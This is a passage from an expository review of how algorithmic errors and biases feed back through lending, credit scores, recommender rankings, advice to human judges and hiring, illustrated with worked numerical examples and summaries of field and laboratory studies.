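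In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice between two similarly accurate models affected admissions decisions at a selective American university during the 2022 cycle. They trained both models on past admissions decisions, one with a single year of data and the other with two. The models gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

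The result makes it unlikely that officers simply followed the score. The data rule out effects much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even one point would be about a quarter of their chance. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously but discounted small differences. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide and didn't use it as a cut-off. An employer with 2,404 applications for one position is likely to use its scores quite differently.

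The experiment tested arbitrary differences between two models. A bias that both had learned from the same past decisions would have affected both scores. If the officers did ignore the scores, errors in the model wouldn't have affected who got in. But the officers' own biases would still enter the next model, because it learns from their decisions.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 20%, and the workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges' departures from the recommended default were harsher for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In another experiment, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the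 least accurate recommendations.

A more accurate algorithm can hurt minority applicants if a biased person acts on its forecasts. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, models a loan officer who receives unbiased but imprecise forecasts of default. The officer adds a penalty to the forecast for every minority applicant and refuses anyone whose total is above a limit. Suppose the penalty is 10 points, the limit is 50%, and an applicant's true risk is 45%. With a typical forecast error of 25 points, the chance of approval is 58% for a white applicant and 42% for a minority applicant. If a new algorithm cuts the typical error to 5 points, the chances become 84% and 16%. The minority applicant's chance falls because the forecast is now less likely to be low enough to offset the penalty.

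For an applicant with a true risk of 20%, the same improvement closes a gap of 10 points, because accurate forecasts put her safely below the limit even with the penalty. The improvement can therefore widen or narrow the overall gap, depending on how many people are near the limit. Khan assumes that the officer's bias stays the same after the new algorithm arrives, which is more plausible in the short run than over several rounds of retraining.

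Khan's model doesn't let applicants invest in lowering their risk, but this is easy to add. Suppose building up savings lowers an applicant's risk from 60% to 45%. With the imprecise forecast, this raises the chance of approval by 23 percentage points for a white applicant and 21 for a minority applicant. With the precise forecast, the increases are 82 and 16 points. The precise forecast therefore gives white applicants a much stronger reason to save and minority applicants a slightly weaker one, even though it is unbiased. If saving lowered the risk to 30%, the precise forecast would strengthen the incentive for both groups.

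Handing decisions to one model also ends the accidental trials that occur when some managers hire people others would have rejected. Human reviewers can restore these trials only if they see applicants the model rejected and hire some of them, and the developer uses the results in retraining.

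## Lending: how a refusal changes the borrower and the credit record

Many lenders judge applicants partly by a credit score, which a scoring company calculates from a person's record of borrowing and repaying. One lender's decision therefore affects what the next lender sees. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the error can feed back in three ways:

- She builds no repayment history. Paying on time would have raised her score and given later lenders more to go on.
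- She goes without whatever the loan would have bought, such as a van for her business, and without the income it would have earned.
- She may come to expect refusal whatever she does. She then has less reason to protect her score, for example by paying a phone bill on time when money is short.

Of these effects, only the weaker reason to protect a score works through investment in Coate and Loury's sense, because it alone involves the borrower changing her behavior in response to how she expects lenders to treat her. The missing history and the missing van would hold her back even if she stayed as careful as before. The missing history doesn't change her ability to repay, so the model's error can persist, but losing the van lowers that ability, so a low score may become correct. A high interest rate on an approved loan can have the same effect as losing the van.

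### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how a single round of lending changes a group's scores. A borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. If the lender refuses her, it stays where it was. For someone who repays with probability p, a loan changes the score on average by

p × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − p) × (points lost by defaulting)

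In the simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes for everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the whole group.

The three-result example works for lending if "qualified" means able to repay. With gains and losses of 75 and 150 points, the group's average score changes as follows:

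| Who gets a loan | 52% of the group can repay | 26% of the group can repay |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who pass the test | +15.6 | +7.8 |
| People with a pass or an unclear result | +24.6 | −2.7 |
| Everyone | −33.0 | −91.5 |

Lending to the unclear cases helps the first group because 76% of its unclear cases repay, and hurts the second because only 51% do. In a group where about 28.6% can repay, lending to everyone with a pass or an unclear result would leave the average unchanged.

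Suppose the lender underestimates the 52% group by 3 points and so refuses its unclear cases. The group's average score still rises, but by 15.6 points instead of 24.6. An identical group that the lender judged correctly would be 9 points ahead after one round, although nobody in either group had changed their behaviour. Liu and colleagues stop after one round, partly because over a longer period changes in the wider economy might matter more than lending decisions.

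They also tested two fairness rules on the 2003 credit scores that the later simulation of borrowers' investment used. One rule required the lender to approve Black and white applicants at the same rate, and the other required equal true positive rates. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Equal true positive rates did not lower the average in either case.

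A lender that maximized profit did not lower a group's average credit score, because it lent only to people whose scores a loan was expected to raise. When a default lost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, it required at least an 80% chance of repayment, while a loan raised the expected score of anyone above 67%. This protection depends on the lender knowing borrowers' chances of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that a lender that underestimates a group's chances lends too little to it, which makes a rule requiring more loans more likely to help.

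### Thin files and noisy scores

Credit scores are also less accurate for some groups than for others. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson studied the credit files of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They measured how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted who would default after applying for a mortgage. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, within two years.

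Their main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring formula caused the gap in accuracy by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, first with a separate model for each group and then with the groups weighted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much, which suggests that the problem lies in the records. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the length of people's records, their past defaults and the types of loan they had held explained 46% to 53%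 of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on file, whose first default is harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes are less steady.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated how much the noise harms applicants. For this they needed to know how risky borderline applicants were, which they inferred using regulators' regular checks on lending in poorer areas. Banks lend more just before a check, so defaults on the extra loans show the risk of people the bank would otherwise have refused. Borderline minority borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time and other borderline borrowers 6.3%. If banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority rate should have been lower.

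Banks approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, about half the gap. It would raise approvals of low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also identify people whom banks now approve by mistake.

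These estimates hold applicants' behaviour fixed, but noise could also weaken the incentive to protect a score. If scores have a reliability of 0.6 for most applicants, their reliability would be about 0.24 for a group with the same spread of true risk but noise with 2.2 times the standard deviation. In Lundberg and Startz's model, where investment is proportional to reliability, that group would invest about 60% less. The real effect is probably smaller, because lenders also look at evidence such as income and savings.

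More powerful prediction software may not help borrowers with the weakest records. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. When they used these predictions in a model of a competitive mortgage market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups and within them. Most of this effect came from machine learning's greater flexibility in relating permitted data to default, rather than from its ability to infer an applicant's race from that data. The study did not follow borrowers after a lender changed its software.

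Limiting lenders' data can also reduce people's access to loans. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* describes a working paper on India, where some online lenders mined personal data to judge people without a strong credit score. Ending the most intrusive data mining made loans harder to get.

### Can a refusal keep a file thin?

Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal access to credit leaves some groups with thinner credit files, which make their scores noisier and reduce their access further. They call this "credit score hysteresis" but did not measure it. Their data show that thin files make scores less accurate, but not how many files are thin because of earlier refusals and how many belong to people who are young or avoid debt.

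The loop resembles the one in Baek and Makhdoumi's model, where a firm gets worse at judging a group it has stopped hiring from. They find that a group can end up shut out even when its members can work to improve their skills. A credit file has the advantage of belonging to one person, so a single approval from any lender that reports to the credit bureaus starts to fill it, even if other lenders keep refusing the rest of her group.

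The share of American adults without a credit score fell from 18.4% in 2010 to 12.5% in 2020, according to *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) by AFSA, an American lenders' association. These figures reflect a 2025 correction by the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, to its widely cited estimate for 2010. The correction cut the number of adults with no credit record by about half, but added almost as many people to the number whose record was too short or too old to score. The percentages don't follow individuals, so they cannot show whether the same people stayed without a score throughout.

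A false belief about a group could prevent its members from borrowing from mainstream banks even if their average repayments were as good as anyone's. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a bank that limits its risk of a large loss. Suppose the bank expects to earn 5 on every 100 it lends to a group, and won't lend if the chance of losing more than 10 is above 5%. If returns have a standard deviation of 8, that chance is 3% and the bank lends. If it wrongly believes the standard deviation is 10, it puts the chance at 6.7% and refuses. Because it refuses, it gets no data that could correct the belief. A subprime lender, whose higher interest rates cushion it against losses, serves the group instead.

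In this model, only the lender that made a loan learns whether the borrower repaid. That assumption is too pessimistic wherever lenders share records through credit bureaus, but some payday lenders don't report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson therefore added payday loans to their models, and the gap in accuracy did not shrink.

### Following borrowers after the decision

Ordinary loan records show little about the long-run effects of a refusal. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that credit datasets are snapshots taken under one acceptance rule, and argues that using rules that are likely to fail just to measure the harm would be unethical. It therefore simulates lending, assuming that repaid loans make borrowers wealthier and that a group's past treatment affects how many of its members apply.

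Researchers can avoid part of this ethical problem by approving people whom a lender would normally refuse. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports a randomized trial in Nigeria in which a digital lender automatically approved some applicants whatever their credit score. After about three months, approval had improved people's well-being but had no large effect on their incomes. Being refused a small, short loan may therefore not reduce income much, at least at first. In Kenya, however, a study by researchers at Harvard, Berkeley and other universities found that digital loans raised borrowers' incomes and employment, as Ngugi reports in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* (2025).

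Sewaid (2021) studied 198,984 requests from 92,382 people who applied repeatedly on a US platform where individuals lend to each other. Self-employed people were 22% more likely to become employees after a failed application, and the figure was 31% in the poorest tenth. The refusal may have led some to give up a business for lack of money and others to take a steady job so that they would look more creditworthy next time. Refused applicants may also have had weaker businesses to begin with.

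The largest recent study suggests that most of the gap in credit scores begins with missed payments rather than refusals. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit records to Census data, and its 2025 version covers more than 25 million Americans. Large gaps by race and class appear by age 25, mainly because some groups miss more payments as young adults. The Minneapolis Fed's summary of the study, *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, adds that the trouble typically starts with unpaid phone or utility bills, and that the gaps shrink modestly as people get older. If the effects of refusals compounded strongly, the gaps should widen with age, but a weaker feedback loop could still be keeping them from shrinking faster.

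Bakker and colleagues also found that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in missed payments, so lost businesses and assets could explain only part of those gaps. Where people grew up seems to matter more. Childhood exposure accounts for about half of the differences between hometowns. Children might learn repayment habits from the adults around them, or that lenders will refuse them anyway. The study does not separate these explanations.

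None of these studies follows the same people from a wrongful refusal to a thinner file and then to another refusal. Researchers have measured how much less accurate scores are when they are based on thin files, and have used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how this affects approvals. The share of thin files caused by refusals is still an assumption, and so is the idea that borrowers take less care of their scores when they expect to be refused.

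### When the error is generous

A default harms the borrower more directly than a refusal does, so overestimating a group can also start a damaging loop. Suppose 26% of a group can repay, but the lender believes that 50% can and lends to the unclear cases. The group's average score falls by 2.7 points, whereas it would have risen by 7.8 with an accurate estimate. The defaults also make later scores less reliable. Blattner and Nelson found an AUC of 0.72 for people with a serious default on file, compared with 0.82 for people with none. Borrowers may therefore end up with lower scores and less informative records, which give the next lender more reason to refuse them.

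The lender will soon notice this error because about half of its loans to the unclear cases fail. Correcting its estimate does not remove the defaults from people's files. Whether the generous error does lasting harm to the group depends on how later applicants respond. If the prospect of easier loans leads 52% of the next cohort to become able to repay, as in Coate and Loury's model, later borrowers gain from a mistake that hurt the first ones, but if it doesn't change how many people can repay, the mistake only does harm.

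Lending algorithms sometimes err in a group's favour. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large American online lender by comparing the profit it made on loans to different groups. If loans to one group are more profitable, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. By this test, the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. Charging too little interest is a safer error than approving someone who is likely to default, because a lower rate makes the loan easier to repay.

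## Recommendation, ranking and advice: how exposure changes effort and judgement

When a platform ranks sellers, videos or job candidates, moving one up moves another down, whereas a lender can approve every applicant it considers safe. An item's exposure, meaning how many people see it, depends more on the order of the scores than on the gaps between them, so a tiny difference in score can produce a large difference in exposure.

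### A two-seller example

Suppose a shopping site lists two equally good sellers, A and B. One in ten people who see a listing click on it. The site estimates these click rates at 10.1% for A and 9.9% for B, so it puts A first. Of every 1,000 visitors, all see the first listing and 200 scroll down to the second, so A gets 100 clicks and B gets 20.

The next ranking depends on how the site uses this data. If it divides clicks by visitors, its new estimates are 10% and 2%, and the gap has grown from 0.2 points to 8. If it divides clicks by the number of people who saw each listing, both estimates come out near 10% and the error shrinks. But if nobody scrolled down, the site would learn nothing about B, just as a firm learns nothing about applicants it rejects.

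Counting views correctly is not enough if sellers adjust their effort to their position in the ranking. Suppose a better listing raises the click rate from 10% to 15% and costs the seller the value of 25 clicks.

| Position | Views | Extra clicks from a better listing |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 1,000 | 50 |
| Always second | 200 | 10 |
| First half of the time | 600 | 30 |

A improves its listing and B doesn't. The true click rates are now 15% and 10%, so even a site that measured them accurately would rank A first. B could match A's 15% by improving its own listing, but if the site keeps A first in a tie, B would spend the equivalent of 25 clicks to gain 10. If the site instead alternated which seller it ranked first when their scores were nearly equal, both would improve their listings.

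The prospect of exposure motivates creators only if their effort affects how much they get. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that matches viewers to their favourite category without regard to quality. Creators then gain nothing from effort, and quality collapses. If the platform sets a minimum quality standard, able creators do just enough to meet it and the others give up.

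### Ratings that make identical groups look different

*Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) shows that two groups of sellers can diverge even if nobody changes their effort. In the paper's model, half of each group is high quality at any time, but individual sellers switch between high and low quality at random. Each seller has a good or bad rating. A sale may correct a wrong rating but never makes a correct one wrong. Buyers see each seller's current rating and group, and decide which kind of seller to look for.

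The share of good-rated sellers who really are of high quality is

1 − δ / (2δ + αs)

where δ is the rate at which quality changes, s is the number of sales each good-rated seller makes per year, and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. More sales mean that buyers discover sooner which sellers no longer deserve their rating. A good rating is therefore more trustworthy in a group that sells more, which gives buyers a reason to prefer that group.

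Suppose a seller's quality changes once a year on average and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. If good-rated sellers make 16 sales a year in group 1 and one a year in group 2, then 90% of the good-rated sellers in group 1 are high quality, compared with 60% in group 2. This difference can persist in equilibrium. If buyers gain nothing from a low-quality seller, buying from a good-rated seller in group 1 is worth 1.5 times as much on average as buying from one in group 2. But good-rated sellers in group 1 also take 1.5 times as long to find, because more buyers are looking for them, so buyers are indifferent between the groups.

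By contrast, any extra attention to one group's bad-rated sellers corrects itself. Frequent sales let the high-quality ones earn a good rating and leave the bad-rated pool, so the rest look worse and buyers lose interest. In the example, bad-rated sellers in both groups make a sale about once every five years, but group 1 as a whole still sells about three times as much as group 2. Che and colleagues compare this pattern to a glass ceiling, because only the sellers with good ratings face discrimination.

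Identical groups can diverge here even when there is only one equilibrium with equal treatment, unlike in Coate and Loury's model. That equilibrium may also be unstable, in which case a slight shift of buyers towards one group starts the divergence. An earlier draft, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), adds that if sellers could choose their quality, high quality would pay more in the favoured group, and Coate and Loury's mechanism would reinforce the gap.

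This kind of discrimination arises only under fairly narrow conditions. In the example, a 1% increase in the number of buyers looking for a type of seller must raise that type's sales by more than about 0.85%. Otherwise crowding outweighs the better information, and equal treatment is the only equilibrium. The ratings must also be of middling quality. Very poor ratings provide little information about any seller, and very good ones are reliable for both groups, so a platform that steadily improved its ratings could first create discrimination and later end it. The number of buyers matters in a similar way. When the groups differ in size, the minority is more likely to lose out in a market with many buyers, and the majority in a market with few.

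Che and colleagues do not test their model in the field. Buyers in the model see only a single current grade, whereas passengers on BlaBlaCar could read a driver's whole record, and reviews there largely closed the gap.

### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early simulation of recommender feedback. According to *T-RECS* (2021), the simulated users have fixed tastes and choose from recommended lists, knowing only roughly how much they will like each item and paying more attention to the top of the list. Chaney and colleagues compared systems trained once with systems retrained repeatedly on users' choices. Feedback made users behave more alike than they would have if the recommendations had matched their real tastes, and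 it didn't make them better off. The simulation includes the full loop between recommendations and clicks, but it doesn't model producers' decisions about what to make.

Later models include creators who respond to how much exposure they get. In an example in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), 200 of 210 users are best served by a mainstream creator and the other 10 by a niche one. Showing everyone their favourite is the best policy at first, but it gives the niche creator less than 5% of all exposure. She is then likely to leave, and if she does, those 10 users lose her work. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure would keep her on the platform, but the platform would also have to show a third creator whom nobody likes.

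*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) comes closer to self-fulfilling discrimination, with newcomers as the underrated group. Newcomers expect few early views, so they put in less effort. The platform then correctly concludes that the group is weak and tests newcomers even less.

Lopsided exposure can also discourage the creators it favours from posting. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a creator's share of a viewer's attention depends on how much she posts and how well she matches the viewer's taste. If her share is s, posting 10% more raises it by about 10% × s × (1 − s). Either of two creators would gain 2.5 percentage points if they split the attention evenly, but only about 0.5 points if the split were 95 to 5. More precise matching makes the split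 more lopsided, so both have less reason to post. In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, more precise matching raised users' satisfaction but lowered total output. The model always has exactly one equilibrium, so it has no tipping point.

### Do creators work less when fewer people see them?

Field experiments on how exposure changes effort mostly raise exposure rather than reduce it. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed a 2022 trial on a large Asian short-video platform. According to CUHK Business School, the trial gave extra exposure to more than 480,000 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers and compared them with the same number of others. The treated creators got 3.7 times as much exposure and made 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality.

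That is a small response to a large change. Seller B loses two thirds of its exposure if the site stops alternating and always puts A first. If creators react to losses along the same curve, a cut of that size would reduce output by about 5%. A real cut could have a larger effect, since some creators might quit altogether.

An average may also hide much larger effects on a few people. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, used an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in which the company showed some users' posts more often for two weeks. For each additional reaction to their posts, such as a like or a retweet, users spent an average of 8.4 more seconds on the platform over the next two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the figure was more than two minutes. A ranking error could therefore strongly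 affect a few users while barely affecting most.

Two other experiments found little or no response from creators. In *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024), AI-written titles brought video producers more viewers, but the producers made almost the same number of videos as the control group (5.246 each, compared with 5.240). *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a three-week trial of a new recommendation method on Instagram. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest, though three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

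Recommendations can also change how much people create by changing what they watch. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* (Zeng et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which a video platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators to randomly chosen users. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides evidence on how exposure affects later recommendations. A platform temporarily boosted celebrity content, and its later recommendations suggest that the system had learned from the boost. The share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by a relative 1.7% for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, and hardly changed for those who had already seen the most.

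Each of these field experiments tests one link of the loop. None tracks whether creators who get less exposure put in less effort and then rank lower, and none involves job seekers. The evidence does suggest that creators on content platforms usually change their effort too little in response to exposure for small errors to grow, unless the way the platform learns from clicks also amplifies those errors.

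### Advice that changes people's judgement

A system's output can also affect the judgement of the people who use it. If their later decisions become training data, a bias could grow even if the people they judge do not change their behaviour.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

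The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy, so favouring the more common answer made it more accurate, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of the nurses and doctors. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on two other sets of answers, each with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad". The model's bias stayed at 3 points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but when they were otherwise random, it always answered "more sad".

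New participants then did the task with a partner. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the partner's, so any growing bias in these first answers came from earlier trials. Four groups of 50 had different partners, or different beliefs about them:

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
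| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change; average 51.5% | |

People seem to have learned more from the AI both because its bias was more consistent and because they believed it was an AI. When a partner disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew the partner was an AI and 11% of the time if they knew it was human.

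The original bias of 3 points grew to 15 in the model, and the people it advised had a bias of 11 points by their last block. These are two links of a loop, but Glickman and Sharot never retrained the model on the people it had influenced, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing. Practice, in contrast, reduced the bias. People working alone lost most of theirs, and in the original group the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones.

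In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

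Advice can also counteract a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence* (2025), simulated AI recommendations strengthened people's gender stereotypes when the advice matched them and reversed the stereotypes when the advice consistently contradicted them. The result held in a replication that aimed for 96 participants per group.

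For a loop to form, people must also carry the bias into later decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) tested whether people who had classified tissue samples with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after losing access to it. Participants warned about AI errors took on less of the bias.

### Images and hiring

Pictures can influence judgement even when nobody presents them as advice. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who saw the generated images, white men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%.

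In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and later of 52. Countries with more gender inequality had a higher proportion of men in the results, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50.

They then showed 130 Americans image results for unfamiliar trades such as peruker (wig-maker). For some trades 90% of the images showed men, and for others 50% did. After seeing mostly male images, participants thought 31% of the time that a woman was more likely than a man to do the job. After seeing balanced images, they thought so 58% of the time. When they chose between a male and a female candidate, they were about 24 percentage points more likely to hire the woman after seeing balanced images.

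However, the mostly male images did not significantly change participants' initial assumption that the worker was probably a man. Nearly all of the difference came from the balanced images. In this experiment, the biased results preserved a bias without increasing it. In a follow-up with 137 people, the mostly male images strengthened the assumption, but images in which 70% of the workers were women weakened it more.

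Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar trades so that participants would have few expectations about them, which probably made their views easier to change. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which search results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%.

The comparison between countries looks at whether society affects search results, though a correlation can't establish the cause. The experiments test whether search results affect hiring choices. To complete the loop, those choices would have to change who does a job, and that would have to change which pictures appear online. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants made hypothetical choices, so their study contains no evidence of either of these changes.

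## Do people invest less when they expect a biased screener?

Someone who expects a screener to underrate her can invest less in becoming qualified, as Coate and Loury's model assumes. She can also become qualified and then not apply, or improve her CV without improving her skills. Only the first response lowers her group's qualification rate. But an employer that sees only applications and its own hires could easily mistake an absence of good applicants, or a clumsy CV, for a lack of skill.

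### Cashiers under biased managers

The best field evidence comes from workers who had already been hired. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain, using records of 4,371 working days. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names, and the study treated them as the minority group. The cashiers had six-month contracts and could not choose their shifts. A computer program set the schedule, so the manager they worked under each day was more or less random.

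The managers later took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts names and adjectives. A manager counts as biased if she sorts faster when North African names share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias and 9% had little or none.

Glover and colleagues compared how minority cashiers' performance changed under a more biased manager with how other cashiers' performance changed. For each standard deviation of extra bias, they found these effects:

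| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | about 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

The effect on absence is large relative to how rarely cashiers are absent, and repeated absence is one of the few grounds for dismissing a new cashier. The effect on scanning speed is only 1.5%. Both effects may be nearly twice as large as estimated, because the test measures bias imprecisely. When people take it twice, their scores have a correlation of only about 0.56.

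Glover and colleagues think that biased managers probably spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. The managers don't seem to have been hostile. In a telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers, and they said these managers were less likely to assign them cleaning, the least popular task. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered. Only half of the cashiers answered the survey, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

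Glover and colleagues acknowledge that a cashier has much the same skills from one day to the next, so comparing her performance across days can't show whether bias led her to invest less in them. But effort on the job also affects the feedback loop if an employer trains its screening model on performance. They estimate that the average majority cashier served 162 customers a day and the average minority cashier about 165, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 176, while majority cashiers still served 162. A model trained on all the records would predict about 165 for minority cashiers, which underestimates how well they do under unbiased managers.

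The firm may have made the same inference without a model, expecting minority workers to perform worse than equally qualified others. It would then have hired only the stronger minority applicants, which would explain why they did so well under unbiased managers. The comparison relies on about a tenth of the working days, because so few managers were unbiased.

### Laboratory labour markets

In the laboratory, researchers can directly change the return to investing and see whether people respond. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, tested what Coate and Loury's model predicts when employers with a low opinion of one group have to hire more of its members. In the model, the group may catch up, or employers may relax their standard for it so far that it trains less and its bad reputation survives, an outcome Coate and Loury called "patronizing". The experiment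 easily reproduced most features of the group catching up, but behaviour departed from the prediction for the patronizing outcome.

The participants in that experiment acted as workers, and a computer played the employers. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports that the workers invested more than the theory predicts. Over-investment raises the qualification rate, but it doesn't necessarily lower the feedback gain. The gain falls if some people would train under any rule, as in Lee and Zrnic's result. But if everyone behaved as though training cost a little less than it did, the rate would be higher and could respond just as strongly to a change in the screener's estimate. Over-investment can still matter a great deal near a tipping point. In the three-result example, the worse equilibrium would disappear if the share of the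 group that trained under the strict rule reached 50%, which is 24 points higher than the return to investing justifies.

People do seem to invest less in training when it makes little difference to whether they get the job. Dianat and colleagues describe a later experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, with a similar design, in which workers invested significantly more after the researchers removed an affirmative-action policy. Workers who were sure of the job had little reason to invest. This supports the part of Coate and Loury's model in which a lax standard discourages training.

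Dianat and colleagues put people in both roles and used a simpler game, closer to Arrow's original idea. A worker decides whether to invest, and a firm decides whether to hire her without any evidence of what she chose. They receive these payoffs, where c is the cost of investing:

| | Firm hires | Firm doesn't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | Worker 1800 − c, firm 1600 | Worker 1000 − c, firm 1200 |
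| Worker doesn't invest | Worker 1400, firm 400 | Worker 1200, firm 1200 |

If the worker's chance of being hired is h and investing costs her c, investing changes her expected payoff by 600h − 200 − c. When c is 100, she gains by investing only if her chance of being hired is above 50%. The firm does better by hiring if it thinks more than two thirds of such workers invest. When c is below 400, there is one equilibrium in which the worker invests and the firm hires, and a worse one in which neither happens.

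The experiment labelled workers green or purple and showed everyone the recent investment and hiring rates for each colour. In the first stage, investing cost purple workers so much that it was never worthwhile. In the second stage, investing cost both groups the same. In almost all sessions, firms still hired purple workers significantly less often than green ones, and purple workers still invested less, as each side had expected of the other.

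Dianat and colleagues then paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers. Purple workers invested more, and discrimination practically disappeared. When the subsidy ended, both investment and hiring fell back. This happened even when the subsidy was large enough that firms gained by hiring purple workers regardless of what they expected from those workers. Some improvement remained only when the subsidy lasted twice as long as the other stages, and even then the groups were far from equal. The firms' stated beliefs about purple workers hardly changed during the subsidy.

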